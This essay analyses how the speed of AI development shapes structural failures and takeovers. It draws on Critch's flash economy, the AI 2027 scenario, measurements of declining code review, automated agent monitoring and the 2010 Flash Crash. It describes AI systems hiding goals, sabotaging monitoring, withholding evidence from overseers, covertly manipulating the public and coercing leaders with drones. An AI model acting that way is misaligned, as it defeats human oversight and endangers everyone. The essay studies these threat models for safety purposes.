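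These substitutions explain the concept well, but they aren't evidence that real competition would produce these outcomes so reliably, because Critch chose the ending each time. Christiano also doubts that competition is the real cause, and blames misaligned systems. One reader who calls Critch's post one of the most important on the subject still objects that almost all its scenarios assume an efficient economy. Large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a company that automates.

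This objection is stronger when events move quickly. A firm with enough money to survive five years of inefficiency would probably lose to its automated rivals over decades, but it would still be in business at the end of a story that takes three years.

How quickly competition eliminates a group also depends on the mechanism. Suppose one group of owners reinvests 99 per cent of its income, while another reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people's needs. If wealth grows in proportion to reinvestment, the second group grows at about 96 per cent of the first group's rate. When the first group is 10,000 times richer than at the start, the second is about 6,900 times richer. The second group's wealth relative to the first has fallen by less than a third, during an expansion far larger than the world economy's since the Industrial Revolution. Christiano used similar figures against Critch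 to argue that owners who care about people would fall behind only very slowly.

Competition through growth alone would therefore achieve little in a few months, unless growth were extraordinary. Imitation can be much faster. A company can buy the software its rival uses within days, and a board that fears falling behind may order the change before the company loses any customers. If competition drives a structural failure in months, it will have to do so mainly through imitation and fear.

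### The flash economy

Critch argues that a structural failure lasting only months can have the same cause as a slower one. He writes that robust agent-agnostic processes can arise regardless of how fast the agents carrying them out act, because the structure of the interaction makes these processes more or less likely. He sorts his stories into slow and fast takeoffs, but asks readers not to focus on the difference.

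In his fast version of the Production Web, which he calls a flash economy, a fictional company named CoinMart launches a digital currency on day 1 and gives away automated bargaining software to encourage people to use the currency. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations, businesses in which code does the work of managers. The organisations search the web for deals that companies could profitably make, arrange them by email and take a cut. Five exist by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Most find within a week that better bargaining methods would earn them more, so they make deals with human companies for the computing power to develop them. By day 90 many can predict the behaviour of human institutions, including the stock market, extremely well.

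Competition can explain all of this. Any of the organisations could have made any of these moves, and one that did not would have earned less than its rivals. Imitation is also fast here, because software can copy a profitable method as soon as it detects one.

The first sign of a takeover comes around day 90, when one organisation sets up anonymous news sites. Over the next ten days, some sites of this kind leak true information about companies, chosen to shift the companies' positions and make them more willing to deal. An unscrupulous human firm might do the same, and between days 120 and 180 other organisations copy the method because it works. The leaks are still competitive behaviour, but they are also covert manipulation of people by AI systems, which the slow versions of the story don't mention.

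By day 150 the organisations have deals with almost every major company. Within six months they have started building mines and large, well-defended facilities. In the second half of the year one of them buys control of many major property companies and builds huge numbers of free homes, as well as robotic farms. Many existing homeowners receive free cars or yachts so that they won't support regulation. The organisations also choose news articles that are favourable to the new economy. Some officials are worried, but the changes seem beneficial, unlike those of a pandemic, and governments are slow to act together.

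Competition explains this stage less well. Other organisations subsidise the free housing because it improves the public's opinion of all of them. But a purely competitive business would prefer to let its rivals pay, since it would benefit anyway. Critch doesn't say how the organisations overcome this problem. They may have agreed to share the cost, or a few may gain enough to pay even if the others don't. If they agreed, they are already acting together in the first year.

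At the start of the second year, a news site announces that one organisation has brokered a deal with the leaders of every nuclear-armed state to get rid of nuclear weapons. Lethal drones were sent to some of the leaders to pressure them to comply. Three organisations then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. One expands faster than the others, but they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a conflict. Over the following months, people realise what is happening but can no longer stop it, and the story ends the same way as the slow ones.

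Sending drones to threaten heads of state is a seizure of power on any reasonable definition. The slow versions include no such threat, although they too have well-defended facilities. The fast version may need one because people could more easily resist the companies. In the slow versions, people have spent years coming to rely on the companies, and stopping them would mean giving up their own livelihoods. After one year, people would normally depend on them less. Many old farms and factories would still be usable, plenty of people would remember how to run them, and states would still have their armed forces. The threats help keep people from using these advantages. Gratitude helps too, since the public is delighted with the free goods and only some of the leaders need threatening.

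The flash economy is a multipolar version of the classic takeover if scenarios are classified by speed and by number of AI systems. Several systems become superintelligent within months, divide the world among themselves and hold it by force. But it also makes sense to describe it, as Critch does, as a variant of the Production Web, because competition produced the systems and shaped most of their behaviour. He suspects that factories that build factories are more likely in a multipolar world than in a unipolar one, since competition favours whoever produces fastest.

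### The flash war

In Critch's other fast story, no AI system seeks power. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically with full force. In the other, human officials watch the system's output and have public instructions to retaliate if it reports an attack. One of the systems malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

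The two versions differ in whether a machine or a person decides to fire. Both involve deterrence, in which each side answers the threat of an attack with a threat of its own. The result is the same whichever country's system fails. The AI systems don't need to deceive anyone or cooperate with each other, and they would cause the same war even if they had no goals.

Such a war could be over in minutes, far faster than the flash economy, yet it would still be a structural failure, so enough speed doesn't turn every structural failure into a takeover. People in the middle of the war might be unable to tell a malfunction from an attack by rogue AI, but the two have different causes. Critch thinks speed makes a war more dangerous, because a slow war gives people more chances to propose peace. He adds that a slow war could also kill everyone if each side reluctantly kept building deadlier robots.

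Only the last stage of the flash war is fast, which weakens it as an example of compression. The two countries must already distrust each other and have weapons capable of destroying everyone. The Flash Crash of 2010 was also sudden, but the conditions that allowed it were older. The flash economy also starts in a world where companies already compete and copy whatever works. A structural failure may be easiest to compress when most of the structure already exists and AI only has to speed up the events within it.

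One could also call the flash war an accident, and Critch agrees that more reliable detection systems would make it less likely. He says an event can be both an "accident" and a "harmful process", and that each label suggests a different way to prevent it. Likewise, the flash economy can be a takeover in its second year and the result of a competitive process throughout. Critch can therefore be right that such processes arise at any speed, even if his fast example ends with AI systems seizing control. His argument doesn't establish how often a fast takeoff would involve enough competition to start such a process.

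### How speed affects the number of competitors

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to Critch's concept and comments online as tkgilbert, defines a setting as agent-agnostic when relations between roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than facts about particular agents do. Understanding what will happen then requires looking at the market as a whole, including whether it has monopolies and whether firms have captured their regulators. By this definition, a process can become less agent-agnostic, for example if one firm comes to do most of the producing and its own decisions start to explain more than the role of producer does.

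A flash war needs only two hostile countries. The other fast story, about an economy, needs more than two producers, because two firms can often watch each other and settle into an arrangement that suits both. Dozens of firms find it harder to agree, and any one of them can more easily break the agreement.

A longer takeoff gives more actors a reason to join an intense competition if AI looks useful earlier in its development. One reply in the forum discussion *What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff multipolar* gives this as a reason to worry more about races to the bottom when takeoff is slow. In a takeoff of a few months, a firm that is not already competing has little time to raise money, hire engineers and find computing power, so competition would be limited to those who had entered before the takeoff began.

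Many people already associate short timelines with a single dominant power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* observes that most plausible scenarios with short timelines lean heavily towards unipolar outcomes. In the hopeful ones, a government works closely with AI companies or nationalises them. In the others, a single AI system escapes control. This is weak evidence about what would really happen, partly because it concerns how soon advanced AI arrives, and AI could arrive soon but then develop slowly.

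Competition also requires access to the technology. CoinMart gives its software away, and every later event in the flash economy depends on that choice. Had CoinMart kept the software, the story might have had a single organisation, or many with the same owner. The slow versions of the Production Web also begin with a published algorithm, but keeping it secret would matter less there because, over several years, other researchers could discover it or employees could take the idea to a rival. In the flash economy, a one-year delay would matter more because the organisations need less than a year to reach almost every major company and disarm the nuclear powers. So even when it makes little difference which organisation does what, the process can still depend heavily on one company's decision on the first day.

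Free software is little use to people who can't afford to run it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* considers a future in which developing models still takes huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and advanced models can help to build better ones. The gap between the leading AI powers and the rest could then grow, and middle-sized countries would never catch up. That would still leave more than one power, but far fewer than the dozens of independent organisations in Critch's story.

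Even a crowded field can end up with one winner if the leader is far enough ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model this with two power-seeking AI systems, the first of which tries to disable the second permanently. The second system starts later, so its defence is ready only after that lag plus the time it takes to prepare the defence. The first system wins outright if

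attack time < lag + defence time.

The model assumes that takeoff lasts equally long for both systems. Takeoff therefore delays the attack and the defence by the same amount, and its length cancels out of this condition.

This seems to support Critch, since a short takeoff alone would not end the competition. But whatever shortens takeoff would probably also shorten the other times, though perhaps not equally. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the lag averages 15, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3. With some random variation around these averages, the first system wins only about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the units are days and we ignore the variation, a tenfold acceleration has the following effects.

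| What speeds up tenfold | Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 days | 30 days | 3 days | Both systems survive |
| Everything | 1.5 days | 3 days | 0.3 days | Both systems survive |
| Attack and defence only | 15 days | 3 days | 0.3 days | The first system wins |

Equal acceleration changes nothing, as with correction cycles. The last row seems the most likely direction of error, because AI systems could plan attacks and defences themselves, while the lag depends partly on how quickly people share discoveries, raise money and build data centres. A compressed takeoff would then tend to leave fewer surviving competitors, though how many fewer is very uncertain. The lag is also shorter when more developers work on similar systems, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out, so a field that starts out crowded has some protection.

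Haste may also weaken defence. Defenders have to find nearly every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work on cybersecurity suggesting that this favours attackers when both sides invest little, though heavier investment may favour defenders. In a takeoff of a few months, defenders would have less time to reach that level of investment unless AI could also search for flaws much faster.

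Arguments that a lead will grow into dominance are easy to get wrong. Kokotajlo argued that one faction could become capable of taking over the world even in a soft takeoff, which he describes as something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says that one of the key arguments had an important flaw. Any such argument has to explain why the leader would keep the same lead in calendar time as progress speeds up. If a year contained a century's worth of progress, a one-year lead would be overwhelming. But if rivals also learned from one another a hundred times faster, keeping that lead would be as hard as keeping a hundred-year lead is today.

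In Critch's flash economy, a self-building factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so the total grows sixfold every day until resources run short. An organisation that starts one day before its rival has six times as many factories, and a week's head start gives it about 280,000 times as many. Yet when one of his three organisations pulls ahead, it agrees to share the planet. This makes sense if the other two could still do it serious damage. Otherwise the leader would have little reason to agree, and the flash economy would end with a single AI system in control.

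The agreement keeps the story multipolar but suspends much of the competition that had driven events. Three organisations have replaced the dozens that raced one another in the first year, and they jointly decide who gets which part of the Earth. Some rivalry remains, since they still fortify their sectors in case of a future war, but their agreement now explains more of what happens than the market does.

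Keeping more AI systems in competition would not necessarily make people safer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer multipolar outcomes. If each superintelligent system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, a single winner would probably be misaligned, whereas a large population would almost certainly include some aligned systems that could speak for humanity. They accept that conflict between the systems might kill human bystanders. The Production Web raises a different problem for their argument because its harm comes through trade. Aligned systems in such an economy would face the same pressure as the rest, and those that spent resources on people might lose influence. If Christiano's arithmetic is right, however, they would lose it slowly, and might not lose much in a failure that took only months.

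Having few competitors could even make it easier for people to interrupt the process. Carl Shulman disagreed with Critch, arguing that a handful of governments have enough power to force a slowdown and are few enough to bargain with one another.

Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, thinks multipolar failure is most likely to happen through particular kinds of market failure, and that addressing these might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Breaking up a dominant firm would make it harder for one company's AI to take over on its own, but it would also add competitors and so increase the pressure to automate that drives the Production Web. A regulator would need to know which danger was more imminent, and in a takeoff of a few months that could change before an antitrust case reached court.

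## Gradual delegation when there is no time for review

Competition can push firms and states to adopt AI, but people lose control only if they also hand over decisions and cannot take them back. In most structural stories, this handover is gradual. Kulveit and colleagues give a detailed account of how it could disempower people. They use "incremental" mainly to describe improvements in AI, since their argument needs no sudden leap in capabilities, but the handover can be incremental too. Delegation is incremental if people take small steps and judge each one before the next. It is doubtful that a three-year handover can meet both conditions.

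### How institutions come to need people less

Pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent. The economy therefore consists largely of people making things for other people. When AI replaces workers, fewer people make things, and those who lose income spend less, so firms have less reason to make what these people want. Strikes also achieve little if AI can do the strikers' work, as do boycotts if the boycotters account for a small part of a company's sales.

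Voting could weaken in a similar way. Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Police officers can refuse an order, and if a ruler treats the population badly enough, the security forces may turn on him or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would remove both risks. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and anyone who wanted to check the answers might need more AI to do it. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that need their citizens less to rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

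Culture has also depended on people to spread its ideas and customs. This limited how harmful those ideas and customs could become, because a belief that ruins the communities holding it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems create, choose and pass on most content, a harmful belief could persist without people to spread it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture may not keep one another in check, because influence can flow in either direction. For example, companies can lobby for the automation that enriches them. Fixing a problem in one system can also cause harm in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports its citizens from taxes on AI companies. This makes up for the lost wages, but it leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer depends on them for money. Likewise, a government that regulates AI-made culture to protect the public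 gains power over what the public learns about the government.

Loops like these take time. Companies have to earn the money before they can lobby with it, legislatures have to change the tax system, and voters may get only one chance to react in three years. If a failure unfolds that quickly, each loop would perhaps run only once.

Another argument by Kulveit and colleagues holds up better on a short timescale. Similar incentives act on each part of society separately, so a firm may automate to cut costs while an army automates to keep up with a rival and a lonely person befriends a chatbot. People could lose influence in each area without one loss causing another. A compressed version of the story would rely on these parallel losses and much less on the loops. This makes the story somewhat weaker, because a government that stayed independent for those three years could still help workers.

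Some defences also develop slowly. People took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and they would need to learn about subtler AI versions of these in much less time. Firms and workers who expect AI to do a job soon have little reason to invest in learning it, so skills disappear even before AI can do the work. Taking the work back would then require years of training people, even if handing it over took only weeks.

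Enough time for review would not make delegation safe. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before automation is complete. Someone who judged each step by its effect on wages would approve most of them. Slow delegation can go wrong partly because each step can look good on its own while the steps together do harm. But a slow process at least gives people time to review ten or twenty steps together, if they think to do so.

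### The size of a step

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each step hands over 5 per cent of the decisions that people still make. After 45 steps, people make about 10 per cent of the decisions they made at the start, because 0.95^45 is roughly 0.10. If the steps are spread evenly over 30 years, there is one every eight months. If people need six months to judge each step, they finish two months before the next one.

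Over 3 years, the same 45 steps would be about three and a half weeks apart, and people would have no time to judge any of them before the next. If they waited six months each time, they could take only six steps. To end up making 10 per cent of the decisions, they would have to hand over about 32 per cent of their remaining decisions at every step, since 0.68^6 is also about 0.10.

| Length of the handover | Steps | Time between steps | Handed over at each step | Judged before the next step? |
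|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 45 | 8 months | 5% | Yes |
| 3 years | 45 | 3.5 weeks | 5% | No |
| 3 years | 6 | 6 months | 32% | Yes |

Compressed delegation therefore fails one of the two conditions. Either people take steps that nobody has reviewed, or the steps are no longer small.

An organisation could try to avoid this by taking small steps and reviewing them in the background. But by the time it learned that the first step was a mistake, it would have taken about seven more and handed over another 30 per cent of the decisions it had left. It might still reverse them all, but it would have to do so after staff had moved to other jobs and while its competitors carried on.

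Speeding up the review would help more, but to keep pace with 45 steps in 3 years, people would have to judge each step in three and a half weeks, and some effects take longer to appear. For example, researchers measured the decline in clinicians' unaided tumour detection after three months of AI support. AI could do some of the judging, but delegating that is another step that someone ought to review.

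Dividing a slow handover among many organisations that each take a few careful steps works well, because cautious organisations can wait and learn from what happens to the eager ones. But if everyone moves within the same few months, they all act before anyone knows the results. Many would also be using the same AI systems, so they might all make the same mistake.

A more basic weakness of the example is that it counts all decisions equally. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's employees receive more open-ended tasks as they gain experience. A new employee might fix a broken export button, a more experienced one might find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. If a firm delegated 90 per cent of its decisions, and nearly all of those were like fixing the export button, the 10 per cent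 that people kept may matter more than the rest, and people could still choose the firm's direction.

How much control people keep through those last decisions depends on how well they understand the rest. A manager who decides what to build next quarter, but relies on AI for every fact about costs, risks and customers, may only be approving a recommendation, though any simple tally would still count the decision as the manager's.

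### How fast people are handing over work

Software development offers some of the best measurements, because programmers' tools record who wrote and who checked each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a target that, within a year, each engineer would complete twice as many code changes with AI's help. The company put no limit on spending for AI coding tools, and it reached the target in the tenth month. According to the company's own labels, AI wrote almost none of the changes at the start of the study period and about 90 per cent by the end.

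The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the rest of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines. The hurried organisation in the invented example has to choose between larger steps and less review, but this company ended up with both larger changes and less human review of each.

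Based on these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that received a written comment rose by roughly two-thirds. People were therefore doing more careful reviewing than before, but they still fell far behind the volume of changes.

This did not visibly damage the product. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the human reviews had been catching few problems, so the company lost little by dropping them. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also warn that a company so enthusiastic about AI is atypical, and regard their estimates of its effects as closer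 to an upper bound than to an average.

The step of delegation here, in the sense used above, was the shift from human to automated review, not any single code change. This shift happened within months, and late in the study the company also began letting AI approve some changes automatically. The company measured its success by counting completed changes, which did not reveal the shift in review, so a company can track its chosen measure closely and still not notice how much judgement it has handed over.

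*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in a study of 54,000 to 162,000 completed changes per quarter. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen by roughly half since early 2024, which the paper takes as a sign that reviewers may be paying less attention. Comments also became rarer on changes without traceable AI use. AI-written changes were less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may explain it.

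Automated reviewers have not clearly solved the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the claim that using AI to review code removes the difficulty of keeping up with AI-written code. The finding rests on survey correlations, and interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to adopt AI reviewers, so the tools might help a little without the survey showing it.

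Delegation at AI developers matters more for the takeover question, because the work they hand over includes building the next AI systems. Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its code as of May 2026. It has also begun to publish an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI does the work entirely by itself). At level 4 Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

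The share of the work that Claude did not lead shrank by about a quarter in six months. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would reach 10 per cent after about four years. That is close to the pace of the compressed example, in which people hand over 32 per cent of what remains every six months. But two measurements are not enough to establish a trend, and a person still supervises the work that Claude leads.

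These figures call for some caution because they come from Anthropic and concern its own product. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research, finding that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. It thought a survey on the use of the company's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI might accelerate research before fully automating it. If METR is right, the absence of level 5 work is less reassuring than it seems.

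Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system examined the records afterwards and flagged around 100,000 a week for further automated checks, which passed about 50 a week to a human reviewer. Business Today reports that the second system flagged one or two records in every thousand, so a person saw roughly one record in every one to two million this way. Employees also supervise the agents they put to work.

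Such monitors are meant to detect dangerous actions, not to assess whether it was wise to let AI take over a kind of work. A company could block every dangerous action and still delegate far more than it should.

The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can become. If human review used to take a tenth of the time and everything else became instantaneous, the work would go only ten times faster. Any further gain would have to come from the review. The temptation to cut review therefore grows as AI speeds up the rest of the work, even if review is as valuable as ever.

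All this evidence comes from software, and even there delegation is very uneven. By the end of its study, *Comprehension Audits* detected AI use in only 17 per cent of changes, against about 90 per cent at the company that He and colleagues studied. Undetected use explains some of the difference. At that company, adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44 per cent in codebases started since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, which could be due to chance. Hospitals, courts and ministries also have old systems, and usually far more rules.

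A few AI laboratories therefore seem to be doing most of the fast delegation of the most consequential work, though some eager software firms are also moving quickly. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, requires people to give up influence across the economy, the state and culture, and these figures don't show that happening within a few years. But a laboratory that lets AI build AI without adequate review could pass on its mistakes to everyone who later uses the resulting AI. Such a failure would begin in very few places, as Christiano expected of a fast takeoff, and then spread as others delegate work to that AI.

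### Power given to a system that schemes

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story of this kind. In the "race" ending, one of two, AI systems kill almost everyone in 2030. People willingly hand over nearly all the power that the systems use to do this.

In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027 its latest system, Agent-4, is a better researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it work at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but outside a narrow area it could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 has learned to hide its goals, and it quietly sabotages research that might expose it.

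The company's safety team finds suggestive evidence of this and asks to stop using Agent-4 until it can run more tests. A Chinese rival is only two months behind. After a leak to the press, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. The handover then proceeds as follows.

| Date in the story | What people hand over | What the AI systems do meanwhile |
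|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Agent-4 continues to design its successor | It designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 gets more autonomy in business, lobbying and defence research | It keeps alarming evidence from the committee and sabotages the monitoring |
| December 2027 | Senior officials and military leaders rely on its advice | It slants the advice and trades favours |
| 2028 | It runs OpenBrain's computing with almost no supervision, and the armed forces take people out of the loop | It agrees with its Chinese counterpart to support each other against people |
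| 2029 | Both countries replace their systems with a joint successor, Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both |
| 2030 | Consensus-1 gets permission to build in areas where people live | It kills almost everyone with biological weapons |

According to *AI 2027*, December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. That was about three months after the vote and two and a half years before the killing. If the committee had ordered a six-month review in October and let the work continue, the results would have arrived in April 2028, too late to matter. If it had paused the work during the review, it would have lost its lead, which was only two months.

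The steps in the middle column resemble those Kulveit and colleagues describe. People grant the systems a little more autonomy each time because the systems are useful, a rival is close behind, and nothing terrible has happened so far. By December Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it prefers to work through existing institutions because people might still manage to switch it off. Kokotajlo and colleagues think their story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

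The outcome is still a takeover, because people meant to give power to a system that served them and did not know that it was working against them. Someone who signs over their savings to a fraudulent adviser does so willingly, but we still say that the adviser stole the money. In *AI 2027*, people likewise gave power away, and the systems also took control that nobody had meant to give them. Giving power and having it seized are clearly distinct only when the giver knows who is receiving it.

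One can separate the two causes by removing each in turn. Suppose Agent-5 did exactly what its developers intended. The committee would still have the same rival and see the same impressive results, so people would probably hand over almost as much, almost as quickly. They might end up dependent on systems they no longer understand, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. But Agent-5 would not hide evidence from them or prepare to kill them, and it would stop if they asked.

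Suppose that Agent-4 schemed but people gave it no further responsibilities. It would still be dangerous, since it already handled the company's cybersecurity. But it would not be advising the government, directing factories or supplying weapons, and people would have a much better chance of shutting it down. The story depends on both delegation, which gave the systems so much power, and scheming, which kept people from taking it back.

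Speed affects how likely people are to find out in time that an AI system is scheming, but it does not make the system scheme. Agent-4's goals come from its training, and the same training might have produced them in a slower world. The safety team had evidence in September but needed longer to make sense of it. Hasty delegation thus makes people more likely to give power to a system that is working against them.

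A structural failure and an AI takeover might look the same from the outside for years. By 2029 in *AI 2027*, most diseases have cures, poverty is over, and people either go through the motions of their old jobs or live on a generous basic income. They trust the AI systems more with each week that passes without a betrayal, as they would if the systems deserved it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version of disempowerment that also comes with growth and apparent prosperity. Taking back a little authority as a test might not reveal the difference, since a patient, scheming AI could comply.

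*AI 2027* presents its scenario as one of many possible futures and provides no evidence that events will go this way. At publication, 2027 was the single most likely year in its authors' forecasts, but their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought AI could plausibly improve up to about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. At a fifth of the speed, the three months between the vote and the loss of control would become fifteen, enough for two six-month reviews. Those reviews might still fail, because by November most of what the committee knows about Agent-5 comes from Agent-5.

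## Who is responsible when a failure takes minutes or months

In most stories of structural failure, no single person or company stands out afterwards as the cause of the catastrophe, and everyone involved can point to somebody whose decision mattered more. A takeover has an obvious culprit, which may be software. Responsibility can become diffuse over decades, as thousands of people each add a little to the problem, or within minutes, as in a stock-market crash.

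### Many hands and the responsibility gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson thought individuals could still be held responsible for what they had contributed. He argued against automatically blaming the person at the top, and against blaming the whole organisation.

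The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in the 1990s. Teams write large programs, often using parts from other companies, and the people who install and operate the programs make further choices. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also removed hardware that would have prevented the overdoses, and had tested the machine poorly. Nissenbaum identified other barriers to accountability, including the habits of accepting bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer.

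The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine if they can predict and control what it does. When a machine keeps learning as it operates, its maker can't fully predict its behaviour and its operator can't fully control it, so perhaps nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Unlike the problem of many hands, which requires many people, this could happen with one maker, one operator and one machine.

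"Diffuse responsibility" can mean that a failure has many contributors, that no contributor's act was sufficient to cause it, or that people have no agreed way to assign blame. These can occur separately. A death by firing squad has many contributors, but any one shot might be enough to kill. A collision at an unmarked junction may involve only two drivers, but they may argue for years about who was at fault.

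A longer failure has more contributors, partly because people change jobs. Suppose 100 posts matter to the outcome and each changes hands every five years, at staggered times. About 700 people will hold these posts over 30 years, and about 160 over 3 years. In this invented example, shortening the failure from 30 years to 3 removes more than three-quarters of the contributors, but 160 people are still enough to produce a problem of many hands.

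A failure's duration has a less direct effect on whether any single act is enough to cause it, because small acts can combine all at once as well as one after another. But a failure that has to happen quickly may involve fewer acts, and each may have to contribute more, as when people delegate in a hurry and hand over more at each step.

A failure's duration matters most for assigning blame, because an inquiry, like other kinds of correction, takes calendar time. If a failure unfolds over three years, an inquiry's findings about the early mistakes may come too late to change anything.

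### The crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, amid worries about European government debt. In mid-afternoon they suddenly fell much further, then recovered most of the additional loss. Slides presented by the SEC (2010) later that month use initial data to show how far two main indices were below the previous day's close.

| Time in New York | S&P 500 | Dow Jones |
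|---|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | −1.78% | −1.51% |
| 2:40 pm | −4.35% | −3.91% |
| 2:45–2:47 pm (lowest point) | −8.58% | −9.16% |
| 3:00 pm | −4.90% | −5.00% |
| 4:00 pm (close) | −3.30% | −3.26% |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates share trading in the United States, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs investigated the crash together and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* in September 2010. The report's account of the crash begins with the E-mini, a futures contract that investors use to bet on the S&P 500 index or protect themselves against a fall in it.

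At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company, which Mother Jones (2010) named as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect shares it already owned, and it left the sale to a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly, were among the first buyers. They don't hold contracts for long, and soon they were mostly passing the same ones back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200, according to the passage quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

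The selling program sold faster when this volume rose. In an invented example, if traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If they then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 50,000, the program would try to sell 4,500, even though there were no new buyers.

By 2:45:28 less than 1 per cent of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop. Meanwhile, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds had gone through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels.

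The crash had many contributors even though it was short. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, analysed records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. Slides from the study list 15,422 traders in the contract on 6 May, only 16 of them classified as high-frequency traders.

The mutual fund company's sale was not enough to cause the crash on its own. Within the previous year, the company had sold at least as much in one day, taking more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. In May it sold much faster, into a market that was already anxious. A fast sale may have come closer to being enough than a slow one, which is some evidence that compressing a failure into less time can concentrate responsibility.

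Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the days before, while the traders they call market makers changed their behaviour. The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of the 75,000 on sale. No one in the E-mini market was obliged to keep buying when prices fell. A trader could therefore behave as usual, or step back for sensible reasons, and still help cause the crash.

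People also disagreed about whom to blame and about some basic facts. FOW's headline attributes the crash to one big trade on a bad day, but the regulators' account also includes the traders who withdrew and the programs that reacted to one another's trades. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the mutual fund company's program never sent orders designed to sell immediately at the prices on offer. If so, the program was waiting for buyers rather than directly driving the price down. A later study, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of the orders were designed to sell immediately.

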